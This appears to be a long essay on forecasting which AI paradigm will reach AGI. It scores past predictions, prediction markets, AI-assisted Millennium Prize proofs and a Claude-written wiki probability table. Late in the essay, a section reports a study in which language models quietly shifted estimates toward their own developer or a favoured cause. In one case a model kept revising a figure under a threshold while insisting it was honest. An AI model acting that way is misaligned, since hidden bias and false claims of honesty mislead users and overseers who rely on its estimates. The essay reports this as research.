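Language models combine neural networks, fast hardware and huge datasets, which ranked fourth, fifth and sixth on the list, each with less than 40%. AlexNet, the neural network that started the current era, had appeared only weeks before the survey began. The ranking looks poor so far, because today's leading systems draw little on cognitive science.

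Still, it is hard to call the ranking wrong, because a coding agent with a memory, tools and copies of itself for side tasks looks a little like an integrated cognitive architecture. The transformer was completely unknown in 2013, so people who chose the eighth option could also claim to have been right, although it is also a neural network.

The percentages also aren't probabilities, because choosing an approach meant only that it might contribute. They add up to about 474%, so the average respondent chose between four and five approaches. Of the 170 responses, 115 came from people who had attended conferences on the philosophy of AI and on AGI that Müller and Bostrom had organized or hosted. Only 29 came from a list of the most cited AI authors. Those 29 don't seem to have forecast better than the others, since the groups' answers differed significantly only on whole brain emulation (copying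 a brain in software), which 46% of the AGI group and none of the most cited authors chose.

Müller and Bostrom didn't put much weight on the list. They included the question partly to make people think about what such a machine would need before estimating when it would arrive. They also found no relevant link between the approaches people favored and the dates they gave.

### Predictions by individuals

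Individuals have sometimes been more specific. The table gives predictions by Rodney Brooks, Gary Marcus, Yann LeCun, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, November 2016 | It is plausible that people will build AGI without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence | None | Open, looks good |
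| Brooks, January 2018 | A generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning will emerge between 2023 and 2027 | End of 2027 | Too vague |
| LeCun, January 2022 | No model trained only on text will learn that pushing a table moves the object on it | None | Wrong |
| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning is hitting a wall | None | Too vague, looks wrong |
| Marcus, mid-2022 | AI will manage at most two of five listed tasks | 2029 | Open |
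| Patel, December 2023 | 70% that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware will bring AGI | 2040 | Open |
| LeCun, January 2025 | Nobody sensible will use language models as the central component of an AI system | January 2030 | Open, looks doubtful |

Christiano's essay *Prosaic AI Alignment* came out seven months before the transformer paper. It suggested that a large neural network might reproduce the quick, intuitive part of human thinking. Developers could then add simple mechanisms for memory and attention, and train the whole system with some mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning. This is close to how companies now build agents, since learning to predict human text is a kind of imitation. But Christiano only called the idea plausible, so his claim could hardly have turned out false.

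Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* argued that scaling might already be bringing diminishing returns, and that AI would need symbols as well as neural networks. ChatGPT appeared eight months later. The essay was wrong if read as a prediction that progress was about to stop, but it gave no date or measurement, so Marcus can still argue that the wall is reliability and that language models haven't got past it.

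His bet from the same year is much better. He listed five things that AI would not be able to do in 2029 and agreed that he would lose if AI managed three of them. One was to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, and another was to turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that software can check. Language models have since translated some extremely difficult proofs, so AI may manage the proof task well before the deadline, but the cooking task doesn't look close.

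LeCun used the example of the table to argue that some facts about the physical world are too obvious for anyone to write down. Within about a year, text-trained models answered such questions correctly. That refutes the example, but describing what happens to the object is much less than being able to move the table without spilling anything.

At Davos in 2025, LeCun predicted that the language-model paradigm would last another three to five years. Almost two years later, companies rely on it more than ever. LeCun still has until 2030, and the phrase "central component" leaves his prediction open to interpretation. If a JEPA planner made the decisions and a language model only took instructions, he could fairly claim to have been right even if millions of people still used language models.

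Patel's 70% comes from *Will Scaling Work?*, an essay in the form of a debate between a believer and a skeptic. He gave the other 30% to the skeptic's view that language models, and anything roughly like them, won't reach AGI. These two options leave unclear where Patel would count a world-model planner that reached AGI in 2035 through better algorithms and hardware, or language models that reached it in 2045.

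Brooks publishes a scorecard of his predictions every January, which few forecasters do. In 2024 he judged that large language models were the "next big thing" after deep learning and had arrived within the period he predicted. A year earlier he had thought the next big thing might be neurosymbolic AI. But language models are a form of deep learning, so a stricter judge could say that the prediction has not yet come true and has a year left.

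Enthusiasts have made bad predictions too. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists and that it was obvious deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus opened his essay with that prediction, because hospitals still needed radiologists in 2022.

### Ruthenis's bear case

Thane Ruthenis, who later gave about 20% to language models becoming transformative or catastrophic, had published a fuller set of predictions in March 2025. Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, covered enough separate points that we can score some of them already:

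| Prediction | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 will bring only subtle improvements and "meaningless benchmark jumps" | Wrong |
| Reports of AI models producing innovations on their own will turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked | Wrong in mathematics |
| Much longer reasoning won't lead to "math being solved" | Looks wrong, but "solved" has no definition |
| Reinforcement learning won't carry over meaningfully to work that is hard to check | Open, with some support |
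| In the 2030s, language models will be useful tools and no more | Open |
| Someone will find a different approach, probably in the 2030s | Too vague |

The last prediction is too vague because Ruthenis allowed the different approach to be "a slight tweak to the LLM architecture". If that approach turned out to be a transformer with looped blocks, Ruthenis and a believer in language models could both say they had been right.

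The fourth matters most for the choice between paradigms, and the evidence on it is mixed. METR found exponential growth in several fields outside software, but models still did badly at designing useful tests and at ordinary work for Epoch AI. Ruthenis wasn't pessimistic about everything, and mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2025.

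Ruthenis also named in advance a result that would undermine the whole forecast, which forecasters rarely do. According to the essay, if mathematics were solved, Ruthenis wouldn't know how to estimate the consequences, and the other predictions might fail too. Several of the most famous problems in mathematics have since been solved, but others, including P versus NP, haven't, so the condition is only partly met. Even so, by Ruthenis's own standard, a reader who found the bear case convincing in 2025 should trust the rest of it less now.

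### The Frankle–Rush wager

One bet about architecture is nearly over. Jonathan Frankle, then chief scientist of the AI company MosaicML, bet that a "Transformer-like model" would still lead in most benchmarked language tasks on January 1, 2027. Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech and Hugging Face bet that it wouldn't. They had made the bet by October 2022, when Potts (2022) interviewed Rush for *Podcast episode: Sasha Rush*. Rush knew both architectures well, having written a popular line-by-line guide to the transformer and another to S4, an early state-space model.

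Nobody had settled the bet by early December 2026, but Frankle will almost certainly win. Raschka wrote in *Beyond Standard LLMs* that language models based on the classic transformer were still the state of the art for text and code. GPT-6 Astra came later and may use looping, but a looped transformer is surely still transformer-like.

Forecasters on two sites have followed the same proposition, with very different results:

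| Site | Date | Probability that Frankle wins | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2024 | 72% | 13 |
| Metaculus | February 2025 | 90% | 16 |
| Manifold | August 2025 | 56% | 126 |
| Manifold | April 2026 | 64% | 129 |
| Metaculus | November 2026 | 98% | About 20 |

The users will_aldred and elifland wrote the Metaculus version of the question. The price on Manifold's market, *Is attention all you need?*, is from seven months before the last Metaculus figure. That time difference doesn't explain the gap between the two, because the Metaculus forecast had already reached 98% in late 2025.

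Part of the explanation is probably that few people were still following the Manifold market. It gained only three traders between the August 2025 price and the one in April. Someone who bet against transformers in 2023 and forgot about it would still be holding the price down. Other traders could have corrected this, since a "yes" share bought at 64% makes a 56% profit if Frankle wins, but the profit is in play money and arrives only when the market resolves. The market's web address also suggests that its creator has deleted their account, so traders may have worried about who would decide the outcome.

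Traders also had reason to worry about the wording. One asked about models like Jamba, which mixes attention with state-space layers. Another asked about mixtures of experts, networks that send each token to only some of their parts, and a third relayed Rush's answer that these count as transformers if their experts are transformers. State-space models are harder to classify. Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* explains that one of them, Mamba-2, can equally be described as a form of linear attention, so both bettors might have claimed victory if it had taken the lead.

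The sites also combine opinions differently. Metaculus shows roughly the middle forecast, which hides how strongly a minority disagrees. If 12 people say 98% and 8 say 30%, the middle forecast is 98% but the average is 71%. On Manifold, those 8 could push the price down by betting heavily. Metaculus forecasters didn't all agree in February 2025, when the site gave a range of 80% to 96.5%.

A smaller Manifold market, *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?*, makes the larger market's figure look even odder. Its price of 15% implies an 85% chance that transformers stay dominant for a year longer than Frankle needs, and across images and other data as well as language. But it had only six traders, so it isn't much of a check on the larger market.

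If Frankle wins his bet with Rush, we will learn less about paradigms from the result than the two might have expected in 2022, because the transformer survived but what developers do with it changed a great deal. Forecasters who focused on network architecture were right about it, but the question had become less important. One Manifold trader gave up a bet against transformers, expecting researchers to lose interest in new architectures and concentrate on better reinforcement learning.

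### Would AI help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem?

Mathematics provides the best test of what people thought language models could never do. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture, without AI.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast between August 18 and September 15, 2025, whether AI would solve another or substantially help to. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the answers of 277 experts, who disagreed widely:

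| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a problem by | Lower quartile | Median expert | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | – | 10% | – |
| 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% |

Superforecasters and members of the public gave similar answers.

Panelists with low forecasts often argued that language models were fundamentally incapable of such work. Several called for "entirely new architectures", sometimes neurosymbolic ones, and one thought that pattern matching "doesn't extend to the deep creativity required". Others pointed out that only one of the problems had been solved in 25 years. Most panelists with high forecasts thought that somewhat better language models would be enough, especially with tools such as Lean and help from mathematicians.

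The optimists' description was accurate, and progress was faster than most of them expected. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on September 8, 2026, within a year of the survey's end. On October 26 it announced a solution to half of the Yang–Mills problem. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude.

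Even in the autumn of 2026, people still underestimated what AI could do. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said "we didn't expect it to solve any" when the company set its model to work on all the remaining Millennium problems. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

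Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* lists other forecasts that proved wrong. A week before the proof, the Metaculus forecast for a proof was 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s. The mathematician Terence Tao suggested 35 days beforehand that a proof needed something beyond current AI and might come in 2050. Claude estimated the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05%, and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. By contrast, Matt Schwartz won $200 on an even-odds bet, made in December 2024, that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026.

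In January 2025, Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind and a group of mathematicians might solve another problem, which press reports later identified as Navier–Stokes, within a year or a year and a half. OpenAI solved it about two months after that period ended. DeepMind's published work on such equations used neural networks trained to solve the equations themselves, whereas OpenAI used general-purpose agents. Hassabis was nearly right about the date, but his forecast would have misled anyone who took it as a prediction that DeepMind's method would succeed first.

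### How the panel's question will resolve

The panel's low forecasts for 2027 will probably still score well because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, as the superforecaster Dan Mayland explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The Clay Institute's rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years after publication. Mayland gave 2% for 2027 mostly because of that wait, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

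Even if a journal had published the Navier–Stokes proof on the day OpenAI released it, the waiting period would last until September 2028, so the 2027 question should resolve "no". A panelist who predicted "no" because they considered language models hopeless will get the same credit as one who predicted it because the rules require a wait.

The 2030 question is uncertain for similar reasons. The prize for the Poincaré conjecture was awarded more than seven years after publication. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize for Navier–Stokes. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute hasn't decided whether to give Alpöge the prize, and that its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era". The panel's question also requires five specialists to agree that AI's part was original, important and probably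 impossible without AI.

A forecast's score therefore depends on the resolution criteria, but its usefulness for choosing among paradigms depends on the reasons behind it. The proofs should have changed the mind of someone who gave 10% for 2030 because they thought language models can't think creatively, but someone who gave 10% because of the two-year rule learned little from them.

### What kind of system produced the proofs?

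All three results came from language models working with software:

| Result | System | Human contribution | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations can break down | About 10,000 agents at once, running on an unreleased OpenAI model | A strategy from two Spanish mathematicians; OpenAI staff steered the agents | Lean |
| Quantum Yang–Mills theory exists | Unreleased OpenAI model | Techniques from the 1980s | Lean, and a committee of five physicists |
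| Riemann hypothesis | Internal version of Claude | Alpöge chose the approach | Lean |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the most detail. OpenAI assigned some groups of agents to the versions of the problem in which solutions always stay smooth, and others to the versions in which a fluid's speed can grow without limit. The agents could run programs and read a stored copy of the internet. When one group solved a related problem about frictionless fluids, OpenAI moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. It later used Codex to pass the best ideas between groups. The agents had an answer after 88 hours and about 130 billion output tokens.

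GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. The proof came before the Lean version, which matters for whether such systems are really hybrids. The order was the same for Yang–Mills. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes OpenAI's statement that its models wrote the proof in ordinary language on September 9 and finished the Lean version on October 16. The agents could run code, so they may still have used software checks along the way, but Lean doesn't seem to have been the source of the main ideas.

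Lean's role in the search for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is less clear to outsiders, because Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. He wrote that he had guided the work to a promising analogy and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Members of the Lean community certified the proof within a day.

An earlier result comes closer to testing a language model alone. In July 2025, an experimental general-purpose language model from OpenAI scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, without a code interpreter or any other tool. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that prediction markets had put the chance of an AI gold medal in 2025 at under 20%, although under slightly stricter rules. It had been reasonable to expect progress to continue through hybrids,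 because Google DeepMind's best system for such problems a year earlier, AlphaProof, was a hybrid.

Language models produced the proofs under the wide definition, though a reader using the narrow one might call the complete systems hybrids, because the verified proof was part of the product. In either case, the decisions went through the language model. OpenAI hasn't described the architecture of its unreleased model, so it could contain something new. If it does, the panelists who asked for new architectures were partly right.

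### Which doubts should the proofs remove?

Few people can still maintain that language models are unable to produce important new mathematics. In 2025, Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, thought they might be the wrong tool for forecasting because they seemed poor at generating insights near the limits of human knowledge. He withdrew this view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) because models were solving important open problems.

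A skeptic can point out that some of the ideas came from people. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the Navier–Stokes solution to a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had built breakdowns out of infinitely many layers of fluid motion, but only with an outside force too irregular for the prize problem. The agents made the force smooth. The Yang–Mills proof extends work by Tadeusz Balaban. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of that problem, says that ten people like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. He knows of no such starting point for the other half of the problem, the mass gap, and guesses that it is "pretty far off".

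This objection is weaker for the Riemann hypothesis. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version, but his first impression was that the full proof worked quite differently. Mathematicians also build on each other's work, so a standard that disqualified Claude for this would disqualify most of them.

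How much the proofs should change a forecast about paradigms depends on why the forecaster doubted language models. Suppose someone gave a 40% chance that they have a built-in limit on original ideas. With the limit, this person would have expected proofs like these by the end of 2026 with a probability of 5%, and without it, 30%. After the proofs, the chance that the limit exists is

(0.4 × 0.05) ÷ (0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.02 ÷ 0.20 = 10%

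If language models have a 20% chance of reaching AGI first with the limit and an 80% chance without it, this person's forecast that they will get there first rises from 56% to 74%. The figures are invented, but an increase of this size is reasonable for someone whose main doubt was about creativity.

The proofs should barely change a forecast that rests on doubts about whether language models can learn on the job or handle objects in an unfamiliar kitchen, because the proofs were about as likely whether or not the models have those weaknesses. Mathematics is also the field where work is easiest to check, and Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve its hardest problems while still struggling to plan a wedding. LeCun can keep most of his argument because he never said that language models would be bad at tasks a computer can check. Byrnes can keep most of his too, because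 he expects them to fail at building a company from nothing, but it is now harder for him to argue that they only imitate what people have written.

We also can't use the proofs to compare language models with other approaches, because no world-model planner attempted the Riemann hypothesis and nobody has built a large system of the kind Byrnes describes. The proofs show that language models can do this kind of work, which removes one reason to expect a successor, but a better one is still possible.

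## What is a probability range worth without a track record?

Readers can look up what Marcus, LeCun and Ruthenis predicted and compare it with what happened. Many published probabilities have no such history. One example is a table in the Longterm Wiki, a website about AI safety, which gives the chance that each of eight kinds of system will be "dominant at TAI":

| Kind of system | Range | Midpoint |
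|---|---|---|
| Heavily scaffolded models | 25–40% | 32.5% |
| Lightly scaffolded models | 15–25% | 20% |
| Minimally scaffolded models | 5–15% | 10% |
| World models with planning | 5–15% | 10% |
| State-space models | 5–15% | 10% |
| Neurosymbolic systems | 3–10% | 6.5% |
| Provably safe systems | 1–5% | 3% |
| Unknown approaches | 5–15% | 10% |

Without a track record, a range such as 25–40% shows little more than that its author considers the outcome possible but far from certain. The numbers in this table are also inconsistent with each other, which readers can check without waiting for transformative AI.

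### Who made the table

Ozzie Gooen, who researches forecasting at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, set up the wiki as an experiment. Language models write all of its text, mostly through Anthropic's Claude Code. Claude also estimates many of the percentages, and Gooen warned that an uncited percentage "might well be a guess by Claude". When a figure of 36% on another page came up in discussion, he replied that he wasn't writing the wiki directly and recommended being "a bit paranoid" about specifics. He then traced the 36% to a report on billionaires who had promised to give away their money, which was possible because the figure described something that had already happened.

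The Longterm Wiki's *About This Wiki* presents the site as a tool to help funders, researchers and policymakers decide where to spend additional money or time. Software grades each page on six qualities, including rigor and concreteness, and combines the grades into a score out of 100. None of the six measures whether the page's forecasts came true. Since May 2026, a notice on the site has warned readers not to rely on the site.

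GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus wrote most of the first draft of the RAND report by Sarma and colleagues, but that isn't enough to dismiss the table. RAND's researchers directed the work, checked the facts, revised the text and put their names on it, so a reader can ask them where a strange-looking number came from.

### Do the numbers add up?

The wiki describes deployment and architecture as independent dimensions. This makes sense, because a developer can put a lot of scaffolding around a state-space model or very little around a transformer. But it means the probabilities within each dimension should add up to 100%.

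The three deployment ranges can't add up to 100%, even though every system has heavy, light or minimal scaffolding. Their upper limits total only 80%. Someone who trusted those limits might sell three tickets for 40, 25 and 15 cents, each paying $1 if that level of scaffolding became dominant. The seller would collect 80 cents and have to pay out $1 whatever happened.

The midpoints add up to about 100% only if we combine the two dimensions (62.5% for deployment + 39.5% for everything else = 102%). Claude seems to have treated all eight rows as rivals on one list, which leaves no clear place for a heavily scaffolded state-space model. If the dimensions were independent, the midpoints would give this combination a probability of about 3% (0.325 × 0.10).

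Ordinary transformers don't have a row either. If the other five rows cover every alternative to transformers, their probability must be between 40% and 81%. That would be the most important range in the table, but readers have to work it out themselves.

Another page of the wiki gives neurosymbolic systems 8–15% instead of 3–10%. The ranges overlap slightly, but a funder who divided $10 million among paradigms by the midpoints would give neurosymbolic systems $650,000 using the lower range and $1.15 million using the higher one.

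Reading the first three rows as transformer language models with different amounts of scaffolding would repair the table, because all eight rows could then be mutually exclusive. The lower limits add up to 64% and the upper limits to 140%, so probabilities within the ranges can add up to 100%. Language models would then have a probability of 62.5%, close to Ryan Greenblatt's 65%.

This agreement is weak evidence that either number is right. Greenblatt's figure applies only if AGI arrives before 2035, while the table's figure is for transformative AI, whenever it arrives. Claude may also have learned its opinion from online discussions that people like Greenblatt take part in.

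### What could a range mean?

A weather forecaster with patchy records might say that it rains on 25–40% of days like tomorrow. That range estimates a real frequency, and better records would narrow it. AI will become transformative only once, so a forecast of which paradigm will dominate has no such frequency to estimate. The probability already expresses uncertainty about the outcome, so the range has to describe something else.

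A probability range could be the spread of opinion among several experts, or among several answers from the same model. It could also describe how someone would bet: a person whose range for heavily scaffolded models is 25% to 40% would bet on them at any price below 25 cents per dollar of payout, bet against them at any price above 40 cents, and not bet in between.

The most charitable reading is that the range shows where the estimate might end up after more thought, which is what Greenblatt's limits of 30% and 90% mean. On this reading, Claude's current estimate for heavily scaffolded models is around 32.5%, and further research would probably leave it between 25% and 40%. Such a range is useful because two people can both say 50%, one about a coin toss and the other about a court case they have just heard of, and only the second is likely to change their estimate as they learn more.

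Someone could also test a range like this before transformative AI arrives by asking Claude the same question several hundred times, with different wording and background reading, and counting how often the answer falls between 25% and 40%. I expect it to fall outside fairly often. Greenblatt allowed for a range of 60 points, while the wiki's three rows for language models together cover only 35 points (45–80%).

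But even a well-tested range of this kind shows only how stable an opinion is. It can't show whether the opinion is accurate, because a forecast of 25–40% is compatible with either outcome. To score the forecast, we have to choose a single number, such as the midpoint.

### How many outcomes does a track record need?

One common way to score forecasts is the log score. Take the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and then take its negative natural logarithm. Lower scores are better:

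| Forecast that language models win | Score if they win | Score if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 65% | 0.43 | 1.05 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 3.00 |

Forecasters get the best score on average by giving the probability they believe. Someone who says 95% to sound confident gains little if language models dominate and loses a lot if they don't. A forecast of 100% that turns out wrong gets an infinitely bad score.

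The gap between two forecasters' scores shows how much an outcome favors one over the other. If language models win, the 65% forecaster will have given that outcome 1.3 times the probability the 50% forecaster did (0.65 ÷ 0.50). A reader who had considered the two equally good would now favor the first by 1.3 to 1, or 57% to 43%. If language models lose, the reader would favor the second by 1.4 to 1 (0.50 ÷ 0.35). Either outcome would be only weak evidence of which forecaster is better.

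A longer series of questions would do better. Suppose that one person always says 65%, another always says 50%, and the events really do happen 65% of the time. On each question, the first person's average advantage in log score is

0.65 × ln(0.65 ÷ 0.50) + 0.35 × ln(0.35 ÷ 0.50) = 0.1705 − 0.1248 = 0.0457

To favor the first person by 20 to 1, a reader needs a total advantage of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 66 questions (3.0 ÷ 0.0457). Even then, the worse forecaster would be ahead by luck about one time in eight.

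Bold forecasts take fewer questions to test. If events happen 90% of the time, nine questions are enough, on average, to give 20 to 1 odds in favor of someone who says 90% over someone who says 50%. But telling apart 25% and 40%, the two ends of the wiki's range for heavily scaffolded models, would take 55 to 60 questions.

The questions also have to be independent. The Frankle–Rush wager is about to provide one result. Ten more questions about whether transformers still lead in January 2027 would add little, because nearly all of them would have the same answer for the same reason. If AI produced one independent result about paradigms each year, a forecaster would need 66 years to build this record.

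### Does skill on short questions carry over?

Forecasters can build a track record much faster on questions about next year's benchmarks, but the people who do well on those may not be the best guides to which kind of AI will dominate in 2040.

Sarma and colleagues doubt that probability ranges for AGI are worth much, because nobody has a record of forecasting it. AGI hasn't arrived by any generally accepted standard, and someone well calibrated on precise short-term questions may be badly calibrated on vague long-term ones. AI researchers know the subject and superforecasters know how to forecast, but there is no evidence about which kind of knowledge matters more. The RAND report also cites Armstrong and Sotala's study of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like older predictions that had already failed.

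Direct evidence is scarce because it takes so long to collect. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, the ideal experiment would be to gather many long-range forecasts made by different methods, then wait at least ten years. Researchers can check old forecasts instead, but many of those are too imprecise to judge.

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) draws on unusually good data. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked people for the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. By 2022 the team could score all of these forecasts.

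They mainly used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Tetlock and colleagues found these averages:

| Subject | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Experts on nuclear weapons did clearly better than other forecasters, while experts on borders had no advantage. Forecasts on both subjects got worse over longer time horizons, but the errors grew 2.5 times as fast for borders.

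The nuclear experts weren't much better calibrated than the others. Their advantage came mostly from picking out the countries that would change. This distinction matters for AI paradigms too. If exactly one of four candidates wins each time, a person who knows nothing about AI could be perfectly calibrated in the long run by always giving each candidate 25%.

The study shows that some forecasting skill can last 25 years, although the evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance. AI moves much faster. Models that reason at length before answering went from a novelty to the standard design in about a year.

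For AI, the most useful result may be that accuracy fell faster on borders, where experts had no advantage in shorter-term forecasts, than on nuclear weapons. It may therefore matter whether AI experts have such an advantage. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025. This suggests that AI is more like borders than nuclear weapons, though the comparison is loose because the questions also covered subjects such as bioweapons and renewable energy.

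According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organizers also wanted to know whether accuracy on short-term questions was linked to people's long-term forecasts. Such a link would show what good short-term forecasters believe about the distant future, but we won't know whether they are right until the long-term questions have answers. The 2020 research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* listed the relationship between short-term and long-term calibration as worth establishing, and for AI it is still unknown.

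A good short-term record is therefore a reason to take someone's forecast about paradigms somewhat more seriously, because it shows at least that the person distinguishes a 70% chance from certainty. The wiki's table doesn't have even a short-term record to support it.

### When a language model makes the forecast

If language models have interests, one that estimates how likely language models are to dominate has an obvious conflict of interest. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' own values influence their answers, and one of its questions was almost the same as Greenblatt's.

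In this test, a user shares a post in which Gary Marcus argues that language models aren't the road to AGI. The user then asks for the probability that AGI will come from language models by 2035 rather than from a fundamentally different architecture. Some versions of the post tag a company, such as Anthropic or Google, but the tag shouldn't affect the answer because the question covers AGI built by any company.

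The team used six companies, a version without a tag, and three wordings, and collected 1,000 answers to each combination. This gave 21,000 answers per model. They then compared the answers when the post tagged the model's own developer with those when it tagged one of the other five companies:

| Model | Change when the post tags its own developer |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About +3.2 points |
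| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | No consistent change |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About −3.9 points |

Claude Opus 4.8 behaved much like Opus 4.7. The models' reasoning mostly didn't mention any possible bias, so even a careful reader would have missed the effect. Opus 4.7's shift was 1.4 points with a formal question and 6.0 with a casual one, and most of Gemini's shift came from the casual version.

A shift of three points is small compared with the wiki's ranges. The difficulty of finding it is more worrying, because nobody can tell from one answer whether a model's values have changed that answer, and a reader of the wiki sees only one table.

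The test also can't detect every kind of bias, because it compares questions that differ only in the company's name. Claude might favor language models in general, or underrate them, perhaps to seem modest. Either bias would shift its answers to every version alike, so the comparison wouldn't reveal it.

The effects were much larger in another of the paper's experiments, in which models estimated quantities that are hard to check, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Estimates from Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell on the good side about 90% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the models had ignored the bet. In one case, Opus 4.6 started at 54 million spots and insisted that it was being honest,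 but kept revising its estimate until it reached 36 million, which was under the threshold of 40 million.

A wiki meant to guide AI safety funding might also bias a model toward one answer. Nobody has tested whether this affected the table. Betley and colleagues also caution against using their results to rank models, because they developed most of the tests on Claude, which probably makes Claude look worse than the others.

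Human forecasters have interests too. LeCun's company depends on world models, and OpenAI's revenue depends on language models. Readers know this and can allow for it, but they can't allow for a model's bias when even its developer may not know the direction of that bias.

### Are rough numbers better than words?

A defender of the table could reply that a rough number is still better than saying that heavily scaffolded models are "quite likely" to dominate. Open Philanthropy describes a similar position, in which a person makes an imprecise forecast to show roughly what they expect and accepts that nobody may ever be able to judge it.

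This is a good defence of numbers in general. The AAAI survey showed how little a reader can learn from "unlikely". Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. If the wiki had called heavy scaffolding "likely", light scaffolding "possible" and minimal scaffolding "less likely", nobody could have noticed that a fifth of the probability was missing.

But the defence works better for Greenblatt than for the wiki. Greenblatt gave definitions and a cut-off year, so someone who disagrees can say exactly where, as one reader did by proposing an earlier year. A rough number is useful in that kind of discussion even if nobody ever scores it.

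Changing "quite likely" to 25–40% in the wiki's table makes the forecast look more exact, but the event is just as vague as before, because "dominant" has several possible meanings and there is no clear line between light and heavy scaffolding. If a model produced the number without a source or a recorded argument, there may be nobody who can explain it.

Using the numbers to make decisions can do harm. A funder who reads "3–10%" for neurosymbolic AI may assume that somebody has already looked into it, while one who reads that experts disagree will probably look into it before spending money.

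### What a checkable forecast would contain

Tetlock and colleagues recommend a "clairvoyance test" for questions. A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it means. The test is hard to pass, and even their own question about officially declared nuclear powers led to complaints about what counted. A clairvoyant who read "dominant at TAI" would have to ask which date to look at, what to measure, and how much scaffolding counts as heavy.

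A forecast that passes the test could look like this, with invented probabilities:

| What makes the decisions in the first AGI system, as of December 31, 2035? | Probability |
|---|---|
| A language model | 40% |
| A world-model planner | 5% |
| Both, with neither able to do the job alone | 8% |
| Something else | 7% |
| No AGI system exists yet | 40% |

The rows don't overlap and add up to 100%. They also give the conditional forecast, since language models have 40 of the 60 points in which AGI arrives, or 67%. The forecast would need some rules to go with it:

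- **Threshold.** AGI could have the same definition as in the eighth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which sets both a level of performance and a maximum cost.
- **Borderline cases.** The forecast uses the wide definition of a language model, so tools such as Lean don't make one a hybrid. A planner does if the system's success rate falls by more than half without it.
- **Judges.** Three named people decide by a fixed date. If they can't find out how the system works, they cancel the question.
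- **Author.** The forecast has a name, a date and a short explanation, and the author keeps old versions online. If a language model made the estimate, the author also publishes the prompt and the spread of answers over many runs.

People will disagree with some of these choices. Someone who thinks a system that uses Lean should count as a hybrid can write a different question, and readers can then see that the two forecasts use different definitions.

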